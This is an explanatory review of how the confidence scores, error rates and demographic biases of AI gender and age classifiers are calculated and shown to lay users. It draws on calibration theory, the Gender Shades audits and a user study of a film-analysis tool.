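# Showing lay users the confidence and error rates of AI gender and age classifiers: effects on understanding and trust

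## What a demographic classifier reports, and what well-placed trust would be

A demographic classifier is an AI system that assigns a person to a category such as a gender, age group or race, usually from a photograph of the face. Advertisers use these systems to choose which advert a screen displays, researchers use them to count who appears in large image collections, and some age checks rely on them. The output is a guess about appearance, and many systems attach a percentage to it. Anyone who has tested a system also has some idea of how often it is wrong and for whom.

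Most people who see or use the guess are lay users, who have no training in statistics or machine learning. Hardly anyone has directly tested whether showing them the confidence percentage and the error rates helps them understand the guess and trust it as much as it deserves. One small study showed lay users both kinds of figure for a gender and age classifier, but it had no comparison group, so most of the evidence comes from related research.

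### From a photograph to a label and a score

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2021) describes a classifier whose code anyone can download, which makes it a convenient example. Given a photograph of a woman at a bus stop, a separate program called a face detector first finds each face and cuts out a patch around it. The patch then goes into a neural network, a long series of calculations whose settings come from training on many thousands of labelled faces. The early stages respond to simple things such as edges. The later stages reduce the patch to a few hundred numbers, called features, and nobody decides in advance what each feature stands for. The last stage combines the features into one raw score for every possible label: two for gender, nine for age bands running from 0–2 to 70+, and up to seven for race.

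A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the scores into something that looks like a set of probabilities, most classifiers use a formula called softmax, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write out as follows for a label k with raw score z_k:

probability of k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose the woman's face gets a raw score of 2.0 for *female* and 0.6 for *male*. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(0.6) is 1.82, so *female* gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.82), or 80%, and *male* gets the other 20%. The classifier reports the label with the largest value, and that value is the **confidence score**. The FairFace code saves a score for every gender, age and race label, but a finished product may display only the top label.

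This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the 80% is a probability in the ordinary sense. Halving both raw scores would change the result for the same face to *female* at 67%, and doubling them would change it to *female* at 94%. Scaling the scores this way never changes the label, so it doesn't change the number of mistakes either. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident* (2022), a paper on systems that monitor drivers, therefore calls softmax outputs "pseudo-probabilities". The formula also can't produce the answer "can't tell" unless the developer made that one of the labels.

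### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Checking whether a confidence score is accurate as a probability requires many faces. Guo and colleagues call a classifier calibrated if about 80 of every 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. A **calibrated confidence** is a score that passes this test. **Stated accuracy** is the share of correct outputs on a test set, as reported to the user. A **group error rate** is the share of wrong outputs within one group, such as women over 50.

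An invented example shows the difference. A developer tests a gender classifier on 1,000 faces. To keep the arithmetic simple, the classifier gives each face a confidence score of either 95% or 70%.

| Faces tested | Right, of those scored 95% | Right, of those scored 70% | Right, of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women over 50 | 45 of 60 | 25 of 40 | 70 of 100 |
| Everyone else | 675 of 740 | 115 of 160 | 790 of 900 |
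| All | 720 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 860 of 1,000 |

Suppose the classifier is given a new photograph of a 60-year-old woman and outputs "female, 95%". The confidence score is 95%, but a calibrated confidence would be 90%, because 720 of the 800 faces with that score were classified correctly. (The 70% score is already calibrated.) The stated accuracy is 86%, and the group error rate is 30%. All four figures describe the same classifier on the same test. For women over 50, classifications with a 95% score were right for 45 of 60 faces, or 75%.

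Researchers often summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between scores and accuracy, weighted by the number of faces at each score level. For this classifier, it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0, or 4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident, as this one is, although simpler networks a decade earlier had not been. They also found that dividing all the raw scores by one well-chosen number, as in the halving and doubling above, corrected the problem well on most of their datasets.

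The direction of the mismatch has since changed, at least for some models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models on everyday photographs and found them underconfident on the kind of picture they had trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points, and the same crude repair cut the error to 1.6. On badly degraded pictures, though, such repairs could make the scores worse. These were not face classifiers, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to gender and age classifiers. But a lay user who sees only "80%" has no general rule for whether the true chance of a correct answer is higher or lower.

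Stated accuracy has its own weaknesses, one of which is that it depends on what counts as correct. Kärkkäinen and Joo could not ask the people in their 108,501 pictures for their gender or age, so they paid three online workers to label each face and kept a label if at least two agreed. A correct output therefore matches the gender or age that strangers perceived, which may differ from the person's gender identity or actual age. By that standard, their classifier got gender right about 94% of the time but the age band only about 60% of the time, so a single accuracy figure for the whole system would mislead about both.

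Reported accuracy also depends on which faces are counted. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested four commercial services on 7,476 faces in August 2019, Microsoft's detector missed almost a fifth of them. Microsoft's gender accuracy was 97.5% when the missed faces were left out and 80.6% when they were counted as errors.

### How unequal error rates became widely known

Specialists had known for some time that accuracy differed between groups. A 2015 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, found gender classifiers less accurate on women. *Gender Shades*, an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), brought the finding to a much wider audience. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for having many women in parliament and a wide range of skin tones. They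 labelled each person's gender from names, titles and appearance. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and they called the lower three types lighter and the upper three darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. None of the classifiers' documentation gave accuracy figures on a standard test.

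| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but at least 61% of each classifier's errors. Poor photographs from some countries could have caused this disparity, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were good quality and had the most varied skin types. The gap remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

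Only IBM's service returned a confidence score. Its scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. The scores would give lay users only a weak warning of errors for darker-skinned women. If they were calibrated, the error rate for this group would be at most 25%, but it was 34.7%.

The other detail is that "error rate for women" can mean two things. Face++ misread 21.3% of the women as men, yet when it did output "female" it was right 98.9% of the time. (The paper's results table has the technical names for these two measures the wrong way round, as one can check from the numbers of women and men. If specialists can trip here, lay readers surely will.)

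Later audits found large improvements at the companies named in the first audit and similar gaps elsewhere. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three services in August 2018 and found that their error rates on darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found that they misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the same group. *Face the Facts* (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, 2024) tested four systems in 2022 and 2023 and found that all four were still least accurate on Black women.

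The gender gap in accuracy doesn't always favour men, however. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained identical classifiers on the two most balanced of five public face datasets. One classifier correctly classified the gender of 55% of Black women and 93% of Black men, but 88% of East Asian women and 70% of East Asian men. The other was correct for 58% of women in their sixties and 88% of men that age. A warning that the system "is less accurate for women" would be wrong for some women who read it.

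### Trust, reliance and why more is not better

Most research on this subject takes its terms from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that grew out of work on autopilots and control rooms. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person follows, changes or ignores the system's output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because time pressure, effort and confidence in one's own judgement also matter.

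People's judgment of a source's reliability can differ considerably from their willingness to rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know* (2026), an interview study of students, participants thought teaching staff more credible than AI systems but turned to the AI anyway, partly because asking a person was socially harder. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system made people's view of its reliability more accurate but barely affected their willingness to take its advice. So a study that shows lay users an error rate and then asks only how much they trust the classifier does not show whether they would act differently.

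Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See give a costly example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Trust calibration means bringing trust into line with real performance. (It is a different thing from calibrated confidence, unluckily: one concerns a person's attitude and the other a classifier's scores.)

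This is why a higher trust rating is no sign of success. With the invented classifier, someone who accepts every output makes 140 mistakes in 1,000 overall, and 30 in every 100 for women over 50. If seeing the group error rate makes them warier of its outputs for women over 50, their trust falls but they are better off. Conversely, a user who ignores the classifier altogether after hearing that "face AI is biased" might do well to trust it more.

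A person who trusts every output at 86%, the classifier's average accuracy, still overtrusts it on women over 50, where it is right 70% of the time, and slightly undertrusts it on everyone else. Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in performance. The figures a user could be shown differ in how much resolution they allow. A stated accuracy is the same for every face, so it can only raise or lower trust in all outputs together. A group error rate allows trust to differ between groups. A confidence score varies from face to face, so it could in principle help a person pick out the doubtful outputs, provided that it is lower when the classifier is wrong.

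The behavioural counterpart of well-placed trust is appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance requires telling right outputs from wrong ones. Agreement with the system is an inadequate measure, because a person who blindly follows an accurate classifier will do well except when judgement is needed to catch an error.

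### Three kinds of lay user

What a person could do with any of these figures depends on where that person stands.

Some lay users only read statistics that a classifier has produced, such as a newspaper reader looking at the share of women in advertisements, or someone using a film-analysis tool that counts men and women on screen. They never judge individual faces, so group error rates help them more than the confidence score of one face, which is nearly useless to them. Suppose a collection holds 500 women and 500 men, and the classifier misreads 20% of the women and 2% of the men. It will count 400 + 10 = 410 women. A reader who knows only that accuracy is 89% can't tell whether 410 is too high or too low. A reader who knows both error rates can calculate the true number of women, w, from 0.80w + 0.02(1,000 − w) = 410, which gives w = 500. Few lay readers will do the algebra, but they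 can still work out that the real share of women is probably higher than reported, because the system misses more women than men. This assumes that the error rates from the test also hold for the new pictures.

Other lay users use the classifier to help them decide something about a particular person, like a shop assistant whose till displays an age estimate. The assistant can use the confidence score to accept the clear cases and ask for a document in the doubtful ones. Group error rates give a reason for caution even when the score is high, if the customer belongs to a group that the classifier often misclassifies. Either figure helps only if the assistant has a more reliable way to check age. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health questions put to chatbots, makes the general point that relying on AI appropriately depends not only on trust but also on the task, the available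 alternatives and people's confidence in their own judgement.

The person being classified already knows her own age and gender, so she doesn't need a percentage to judge whether the label is right. She could use a figure to choose another way of proving her age before the camera gets it wrong, or to support a complaint afterwards with evidence that the system often fails people like her. For some people, every available label is wrong. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), which treats gender as a matter of self-identification, cites a 2019 test in which commercial services did worse on transgender people and could not label non-binary people at all. A two-label classifier will still divide its 100% between *female* and *male* for a non-binary person, and may well report a high score. The classified person's own trust matters less than that of whoever acts on the output, because she is the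 one who suffers if a shop assistant or a website operator overtrusts the classifier.

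## What confidence scores and error rates can and cannot tell a reader

A reader who makes no arithmetic mistakes can learn a lot from a confidence score and a set of error rates, but less than the figures seem to provide. That reader is a fair standard for judging how well lay users understand the figures, since nobody can blame lay users for missing information that the figures don't contain.

### One score, two meanings

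If a gender classifier labels 1,000 faces "female, 90%" and 900 of those people are women, its confidence is calibrated at that level. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The faces could then be split into two groups, A and B, such as younger and older people.

| Faces with the output "female, 90%" | Women among them | What "90%" is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A: 800 | 760 | 95% |
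| Group B: 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All: 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Group B supplies a fifth of the faces and 60 of the 100 errors.

The invented classifier described earlier had the same fault: when it gave a score of 95% for women over 50, it was right only 75% of the time. Both lack **calibration within groups**. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define this as a match, for every score and in each group separately, between the score and the share of people given it who belong to the category. Without it, they point out, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently, because their chances differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), which reviews tools that predict reoffending, treats calibration as a fairness problem when it holds in one group and fails in another.

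A reader usually cannot tell from a confidence score and a group's error rate whether the scores are accurate for that group. If a classifier is wrong on 30% of 200 faces in group B, it may have given all 200 a score of 90% and labeled 140 correctly, in which case "90%" means 70%. Or it may have given 100 faces a score of 90% and labeled 90 of them correctly, and given the other 100 a score of 50% and labeled 50 correctly. The error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the scores are accurate. Only a table of accuracy by score and by group would distinguish the two. A developer who has such a table can rescale the scores for each group, but for a face classifier that means first guessing the group from the same photograph.

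The average confidence over many outputs is a weaker guide still. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, found researchers vouching for a gender classifier by quoting its average confidence, 95.22%. That number equals the accuracy only if the scores are calibrated on those pictures, which is the very thing in doubt. In another study that Keyes quotes, researchers compared a classifier's labels with words such as "husband" and "mom" in Twitter users' descriptions of themselves. The labels agreed for 82% of 2,433 women and 86% of 2,033 men. (Some of the mismatches may come from profile pictures that show somebody else.)

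A single confident mistake proves very little. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, mention a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket whose gender the commercial service Clarifai got wrong with a confidence of 0.951. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong about once in every 20 outputs at that confidence level.

It would be natural to ask for more than calibration within groups, and to want the classifier to be equally good at recognising members of each group. Often it can't be both. Suppose that 50% of the men in some set of films are over 50, but only 30% of the women. If the scores for "over 50" are calibrated within each group, they must average 50% among the men and 30% among the women. Now require that people who really are over 50 get the same average score, x, whether they are men or women, and that younger people get the same average score,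 y. Then:

men: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

women: 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is a classifier that is always certain and never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of members in the category. They also showed that the conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

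*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups of equal size, with base rates of 50% and 30%. Using a separate cut-off for each group made the error rates equal. But in the group with the 30% base rate, the share of positive labels that were correct fell from 68.5% to 53.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 75.1% to 72.9%.

For age labels, some unevenness between groups is therefore unavoidable wherever the groups differ in age. But the theorem does little to justify gender errors that vary with skin tone. In the parliamentary portraits that Buolamwini and Gebru used, women made up about 46% of the darker-skinned people and 43% of the lighter-skinned people. Those base rates are too close to make a gap anywhere near 34 percentage points unavoidable.

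### Errors that cancel out

Someone reading the share of women in a film cares about the total, which can be right even when many faces are mislabeled. Another hypothetical classifier labels 20 of 100 women as men and 20 of 100 men as women. It reports 80 + 20 = 100 women among 200 people, so the predicted and actual shares are both 50%, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (Taka, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a film-analysis tool with a bias chart that sets predicted shares beside actual ones. A chart like that would show two identical bars for this classifier.

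The errors cancelled in the total because there were as many women as men. In a film with 100 women and 300 men, the same classifier would label 80 of the women and 60 of the men as women. It would report 140 women out of 400, or 35%, when the true share is 25%. So even if a chart shows no bias on a balanced test set, there can be a large bias in the results for the film the reader is looking at.

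The more accurate classifier can give a worse estimate of the share of women in a set of photos. Women made up 44.6% of Buolamwini and Gebru's portraits. Face++ had a higher overall accuracy than IBM, but the error rates for women and men imply that Face++ would have classified 35.5% of the portraits as women and IBM 38.6%. Nearly all of Face++'s mistakes were women classified as men, while some of IBM's mistakes were offset by men classified as women.

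A stated accuracy does not show which groups a classifier mislabels more often. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment with several models that guessed a personal characteristic with accuracies between 82% and 85%. Researchers then used the guesses to check whether another system treated groups fairly. Despite the similar accuracies, differences in who got the wrong label could distort the result of that check.

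### Correcting a reported share

Separate error rates for people inside and outside a category distinguish those wrongly left out from those wrongly included. The method that recovered the true count of 500 women from a reported 410 in the earlier example works for any category, and two terms from medical testing help state it generally. For the category "over 50", **sensitivity** is the share of people over 50 whom the classifier labels "over 50", and **specificity** is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves out. Each is 100% minus the error rate for that group.

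The reported share has two sources, the older people whom the classifier labels correctly and the younger people whom it labels "over 50" by mistake:

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

reported share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Moving the last two terms to the other side and dividing gives the correction:

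true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In another invented example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97% labels 9% of the faces in a film "over 50". The true share is (0.09 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.57, or about 10.5%.

That correction is smaller than one might expect because younger faces wrongly labeled as older make up for most of the older faces the classifier misses. A reader who knew only that it misses 40% of older faces might divide 9% by 0.6 and get 15%, which is too high.

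For small categories, the formula's result depends heavily on the specificity. If the real specificity on this film were 95%, the true share would be 7.3%, and if it were 99%, the true share would be 13.6%. A much larger error in the sensitivity, 10 points either way, would only move the result to between 9.0% and 12.8%. The formula can also give an impossible result. If the classifier had labelled just 2% of the faces "over 50", the corrected share would be −1.8%, probably because the error rates from the test don't fit the film or because the film has too few faces for the percentages to be stable. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 100%, the formula divides by zero, because the classifier gives the label to older and younger people at the same rate and its labels contain no information about age.

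### Why 30% of the "over 50" labels are wrong

The same example has a less comfortable side for anybody who looks at individual labels. Here it is for 1,000 faces, rounded to whole people:

| | Labelled "over 50" | Labelled "50 or under" | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 50 | 63 | 42 | 105 |
| 50 or under | 27 | 868 | 895 |
| All | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Of the 90 faces that the classifier labels "over 50", 27 (30%) belong to younger people, even though it gets 93% of all faces right and puts that label on only 3% of younger faces. The share is this high because younger faces far outnumber older ones. The classifier wrongly labels 3% of the 895 younger faces "over 50", which is 27 faces, and correctly labels 60% of the 105 older faces, which is 63.

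The share of "over 50" labels that are wrong depends heavily on the mix of people, even if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If half of the faces in a film are over 50, there would be 300 correct "over 50" labels and 15 wrong ones, so about 5% of the labels would be wrong. If only 2% of the faces are over 50, there would be 12 correct labels and 29 wrong ones, so about 71% would be wrong.

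In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) give a well-known medical example, a mammogram with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. According to the paper, even physicians have given the test's sensitivity as the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

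A shop assistant or a film researcher looking at one label wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. To work that out from an error rate such as "wrong for 3% of younger people", they also need the base rate. A calibrated confidence score gives that likelihood directly, but only because it incorporates the base rate in the pictures the developer used to check it.

### When the test pictures are not like the new ones

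All of these calculations apply error rates measured on one set of pictures to another. Confidence scores also become less reliable when the base rate changes. Von Felten and colleagues describe a disease-screening tool trained on data from a dengue outbreak. After the outbreak ends, the tool may still diagnose dengue too often and miss more common illnesses. An age classifier trained on pictures in which a third of the people were over 50 could make similar errors on a film about teenagers.

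In principle, sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the base rate, but they do change with picture quality. Buolamwini and Gebru chose official portraits, with cooperative sitters, fixed poses and decent light, and expected higher error rates on less controlled pictures. Film is less controlled, since faces turn away, blur and pass through shadow. A group's error rate is also an average over the members of the group who were in the test. Face++'s error rate of 21.3% for women, for instance, combines 34.5% for darker-skinned women with 6.0% for lighter-skinned ones. Using the 21.3% figure to correct the count for a film whose actresses are nearly all light-skinned would make the share of women too high.

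Reasoning from the published figures cannot reveal such a mismatch, except when it occasionally produces an impossible answer. Someone has to label a sample of the new pictures by hand and compare.

### People without a label

For some people there is no error rate to publish. Scheuerman and colleagues collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that users had put on their own pictures. They ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft and averaged the results.

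| Hashtag | Average accuracy of the four services |
| --- | --- |
| Woman | 98.3% |
| Man | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 70.5% |
| Non-binary, agender, genderqueer | 0% by definition |

The zero needed no test, because the services have only two labels. Averaging over the four hashtags that have a possible right answer gives an accuracy of 88%, and averaging over all seven gives 51%. (Neither number describes the general population, in which most people are neither trans nor non-binary.)

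Ordinary test sets hide the problem in two ways. If one face in 200 belongs to a trans man, the drop in accuracy from 97.6% to 70.5% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, too little to notice. And where the labels record perceived gender, as in the FairFace data, a misgendering can count as correct, because the people who labelled the pictures may have taken a trans man for a woman just as the classifier does.

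Adding more gender labels would help only some of the people left out. In *Fairness through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish people whom a classifier puts in the wrong category, including non-binary people who could be given their own label, from people who reject being sorted this way at all. Every output is wrong for the second group, no matter how many labels there are.

### Whether to classify gender at all

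Keyes concludes that designers should not build or deploy automatic gender recognition, even with better figures. Of the 58 research papers on the technology that Keyes reviewed, published between 1995 and 2017, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories and 72.4% treated it as something that can't change. Because the resulting errors fall mainly on trans people, who already face the same treatment in most other systems, Keyes considers them discrimination rather than a tolerable error rate. Keyes also argues that adding trans people to the training data wouldn't fix this, because gender is something people know about themselves, so a "trans-inclusive" system that assigns it to them without their consent is a contradiction in terms.

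Some of the papers proposed using gender recognition to control access to bathrooms and alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walks in. Keyes points out that the operator may call the police.

Scheuerman and colleagues are less absolute, advising designers to first ask what gender classification is for and to consider dropping it. A cosmetics company that wants to reach people who wear make-up, for example, would do better with a label for make-up than with one for gender. But they also point out that anyone who wants to detect and reduce bias against women needs some record of who the women are.

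If Keyes is right, publishing accuracy figures can itself do harm by making a meaningless measurement seem respectable. Some evidence suggests this happens among researchers. One paper that Keyes quotes justified its use of Face++ by saying that earlier authors had found it reliable.

People who measure the bias of these systems mostly accept the criticism of the categories. Buolamwini and Gebru call the two-label view of gender reductionist and say they used it because the companies' products did. Quaresmini and Zanotti reply in *Fairness through Feedback* that such classification is questionable but "already happening", and propose letting people correct the label they receive. That could help a customer who sees her own label on a screen, but not the reader of a film statistic. Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Saving Face* that a well-meant audit of face analysis can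 hurt the people it should protect.

The two camps agree on more than it seems, since Keyes also asks for an audit of leading systems on pictures of trans people to establish how bad the errors are. They disagree about whether a bad result should lead to repair and disclosure or to withdrawal. The case for withdrawal seems strongest when a label decides something for a living person, such as whether a door opens. It is weaker when a classifier is used to count fictional characters by how they look, because perceived gender is then close to what the reader wants to know, although a two-way count still has no place for a non-binary character. In either case, readers need to be told in words that the system estimates perceived gender and has only two labels, because a percentage conveys neither fact.

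### Three predictions about disclosure

What actual lay users do with these figures is a separate matter, and there are three plausible and incompatible guesses about it.

An optimistic hypothesis is that users adjust their trust to match the classifier's reliability when they see its figures, so good figures raise trust and poor ones lower it. Users shown the figures for groups A and B would then trust a "90%" output for group A about 25 percentage points more than one for group B.

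Another guess is that seeing any figure, even a poor one, might make people trust the classifier more, because a percentage looks scientific and an admission of error looks honest. Higher trust among users who saw poor figures than among similar users who saw none would support this guess.

Showing error rates may instead alarm users, many of whom may never have thought about errors until they saw a chart of them. In that case, trust should fall even among those who learn that the classifier is very accurate.

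An experiment can separate the three by randomly assigning people to see good figures, poor figures or none. Von Felten and colleagues use a method in which each person answers first, then sees the AI system's answer and may switch. The experiment should record how often people who were wrong switch to a correct output, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the output is wrong.

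| If disclosure... | Trust after good figures | Trust after poor figures | Switching to right outputs | Holding out against wrong outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| informs | rises | falls | rises | rises |
| reassures | rises | rises | rises | falls |
| alarms | falls | falls | falls | rises |

The last two columns fairly test only figures that differ between faces or groups, because a single stated accuracy can only make people switch more or less often overall.

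The trust columns are also hard to interpret because the right response depends on what people believed beforehand. On reading that a classifier is 86% accurate, someone who assumed it was nearly perfect should trust it less, while someone who expected 60% should trust it more. If most users expect near perfection, almost any honest figure will lower their trust, and researchers who don't ask about prior expectations could easily mistake that drop for alarm.

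## User studies of tools that display a gender or age classifier's confidence or bias

Taka and colleagues built a tool that counts the faces in a film by perceived gender and age. They showed 30 people its results for three films, with the classifiers' confidence and what they call "bias" under each result. This is the closest any study comes to examining whether such figures help lay users. Because every participant saw the figures, the study can't show whether they inform, reassure or alarm people. But the researchers also asked participants what the numbers meant, and the answers revealed problems that theory alone would not have predicted.

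### Three films, three charts

The tool first runs a face detector over the film. CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, then turns each face into a list of numbers, which two simple classifiers use to predict gender (female or male) and age (one of the nine bands in the FairFace data). On FairFace's test photographs, the gender classifier was right 96.2% of the time and the age classifier 60.1%, close to the best published results of 97.5% and 62.3%. The ready-made classifiers in DeepFace, a free software library, were right 77.9% and 26.6% of the time on the same photographs.

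The charts, however, combine the nine age bands into two groups, "up to 50" and "over 50", and put each face in the group with the larger total score. Suppose a face gets 40% for 40–49, 35% for 50–59 and 25% for 60–69. The most likely band is 40–49, but the tool counts the face as over 50 because the two older bands total 60%. This rule is sensible, but the 60.1% accuracy is for the nine bands and doesn't describe the labels in the charts. The two-group labels are probably right a good deal more often, since mistaking a 25-year-old for a 35-year-old doesn't change the group, but Taka and colleagues don't report the accuracy of these labels. They also didn't label any faces from the films by hand, so nobody knows how accurate either classifier was on the material that participants saw.

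| Film | Faces found | Female | Over 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mamma Mia!* (2008) | 6,841 | 68.3% | 12.5% |
| *The Best Exotic Marigold Hotel* (2011) | 2,723 | 66.7% | 46.3% |
| *Black Panther* (2018) | 2,677 | 27.2% | 8.9% |

Each film had doughnut charts with the main percentage in the centre and an inner ring that split the faces by gender and age together. Pop-ups gave the exact shares. A line of text below the charts gave the classifiers' confidence, which the tool calculated by averaging the winning label's score across all faces in the film, once for gender and once for age. Viewers therefore saw one average per classifier for thousands of faces and couldn't tell which faces had doubtful labels.

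At the bottom, pairs of bars showed the "bias" by comparing each category's actual share with the share the classifier predicted, such as the actual and predicted percentage of women. The shares came from FairFace's test photographs, not from the film, so the bars must have been the same for all three films.

Taka and colleagues recruited 30 participants through University of Glasgow mailing lists and social media. Only four were over 40. A questionnaire asked whether they had programming experience or some familiarity with machine learning or statistics. The results combine all participants, so they don't show whether lay users did worse than the rest. The study withheld the films' titles so that nobody could answer from memory.

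### Most people found the numbers, and fewer knew what they counted

For each question, Taka and colleagues estimated the probability that a person like their participants would answer correctly, with an interval that should contain the true value 94% of the time.

| Question | Answers offered, besides "I don't know" | Probability of a right answer (94% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For which film is the AI most confident about age? | 3 | 0.75 (0.61–0.89) |
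| Which groups is the AI likely to under-detect? | 4, several allowed | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
| Which film favours women over 50? | 3 | 0.78 (0.64–0.91) |
| What does "Female 27%" mean? | 4 | 0.62 (0.47–0.78) |
| Which group appears least in *Black Panther*? | 4 | 0.59 (0.43–0.75) |

Taka and colleagues compare all of these results with a line at 0.5, which they describe as the score of random responses. That is true only for questions with two possible answers. A guesser is right a third of the time with three films to choose from and a quarter of the time with four answers, so the line makes some results look weaker than they are. They call the evidence on "Female 27%" "not strong" because its interval crosses 0.5, but even the bottom of the interval is far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

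The raw count is more worrying than the interval. Only 19 of the 30 knew that 27% was the share of on-screen appearances. Seven took it for the share of the cast and four for the share of the characters, although the chart's title mentioned appearances. These shares can be very different. A film with one woman in nearly every scene and ten men who each appear briefly could be mostly female by appearances and 9% female by cast. Someone who misreads the chart this way could draw the wrong conclusion about the film even if they knew every error rate.

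About 23 of the 30 participants found the film with the most confident age predictions, judging from the estimate of 0.75. They had to pick the largest of three printed percentages, which a person can do without knowing what confidence means. Participants were not asked how many wrong labels to expect at a given confidence, or whether a film with a higher average necessarily had more accurate labels, which it doesn't unless the scores are calibrated on film faces. The result is therefore good evidence that people could locate the figure, but it provides almost no evidence that they understood it.

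The 0.79 for under-detected groups is the hardest score to interpret. It is the share of tick boxes answered correctly, not the share of people who named the right group. People could tick four boxes: female, male, up to 50 and over 50. Taka and colleagues scored each box separately, so a box correctly left blank counted as a right answer. They excluded the four people who chose "I don't know", which leaves 26 people and 104 boxes, of which about 83 must have been right.

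Suppose that one group was the correct answer and that everyone ticked exactly one box. A person who picked the right group scored 4 out of 4. A person who picked a wrong one still scored 2 out of 4, thanks to the two boxes that they rightly left alone. If r people picked the right group, then:

4r + 2 × (26 − r) = 83

This gives r = 15.5, so 15 or 16 people would have named the right group, about half of the original 30. Other patterns of ticking would give a higher or lower number. On the same assumptions, someone who ticked a box at random would score 0.625 on average, so the 0.5 line is too low a baseline for this result. The interval is narrower than the others largely because the analysis treats one person's four boxes as independent answers.

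The question about *Black Panther* went wrong for a different reason. Its chart showed no women over 50. Eighteen people chose that group as the one that appears least, and seven chose men over 50, the smallest group that did appear. Taka and colleagues accept both answers as defensible, which makes 25 of the 30 people right.

The zero is questionable. Angela Bassett, who plays the hero's mother in *Black Panther*, was in her late fifties when she made the film. The classifier estimates perceived age, so this may not count as a mistake by that standard, but the chart would mislead anyone using it as evidence about older actresses. The participants could hardly have noticed the problem, because they didn't know which film it was.

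### Trust ratings with nothing to compare them to

Participants then rated how confident they were in the classifiers' labels, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

| Rated item | Average out of 5 (94% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence in the gender labels | 3.29 (2.93–3.64) |
| Confidence in the age labels | 2.58 (2.27–2.85) |
| Usefulness of the AI's confidence figures | 3.61 (3.20–4.03) |
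| Usefulness of the bias figures | 3.77 (3.39–4.14) |
| Usefulness of the doughnut charts | 3.09 (2.75–3.44) |

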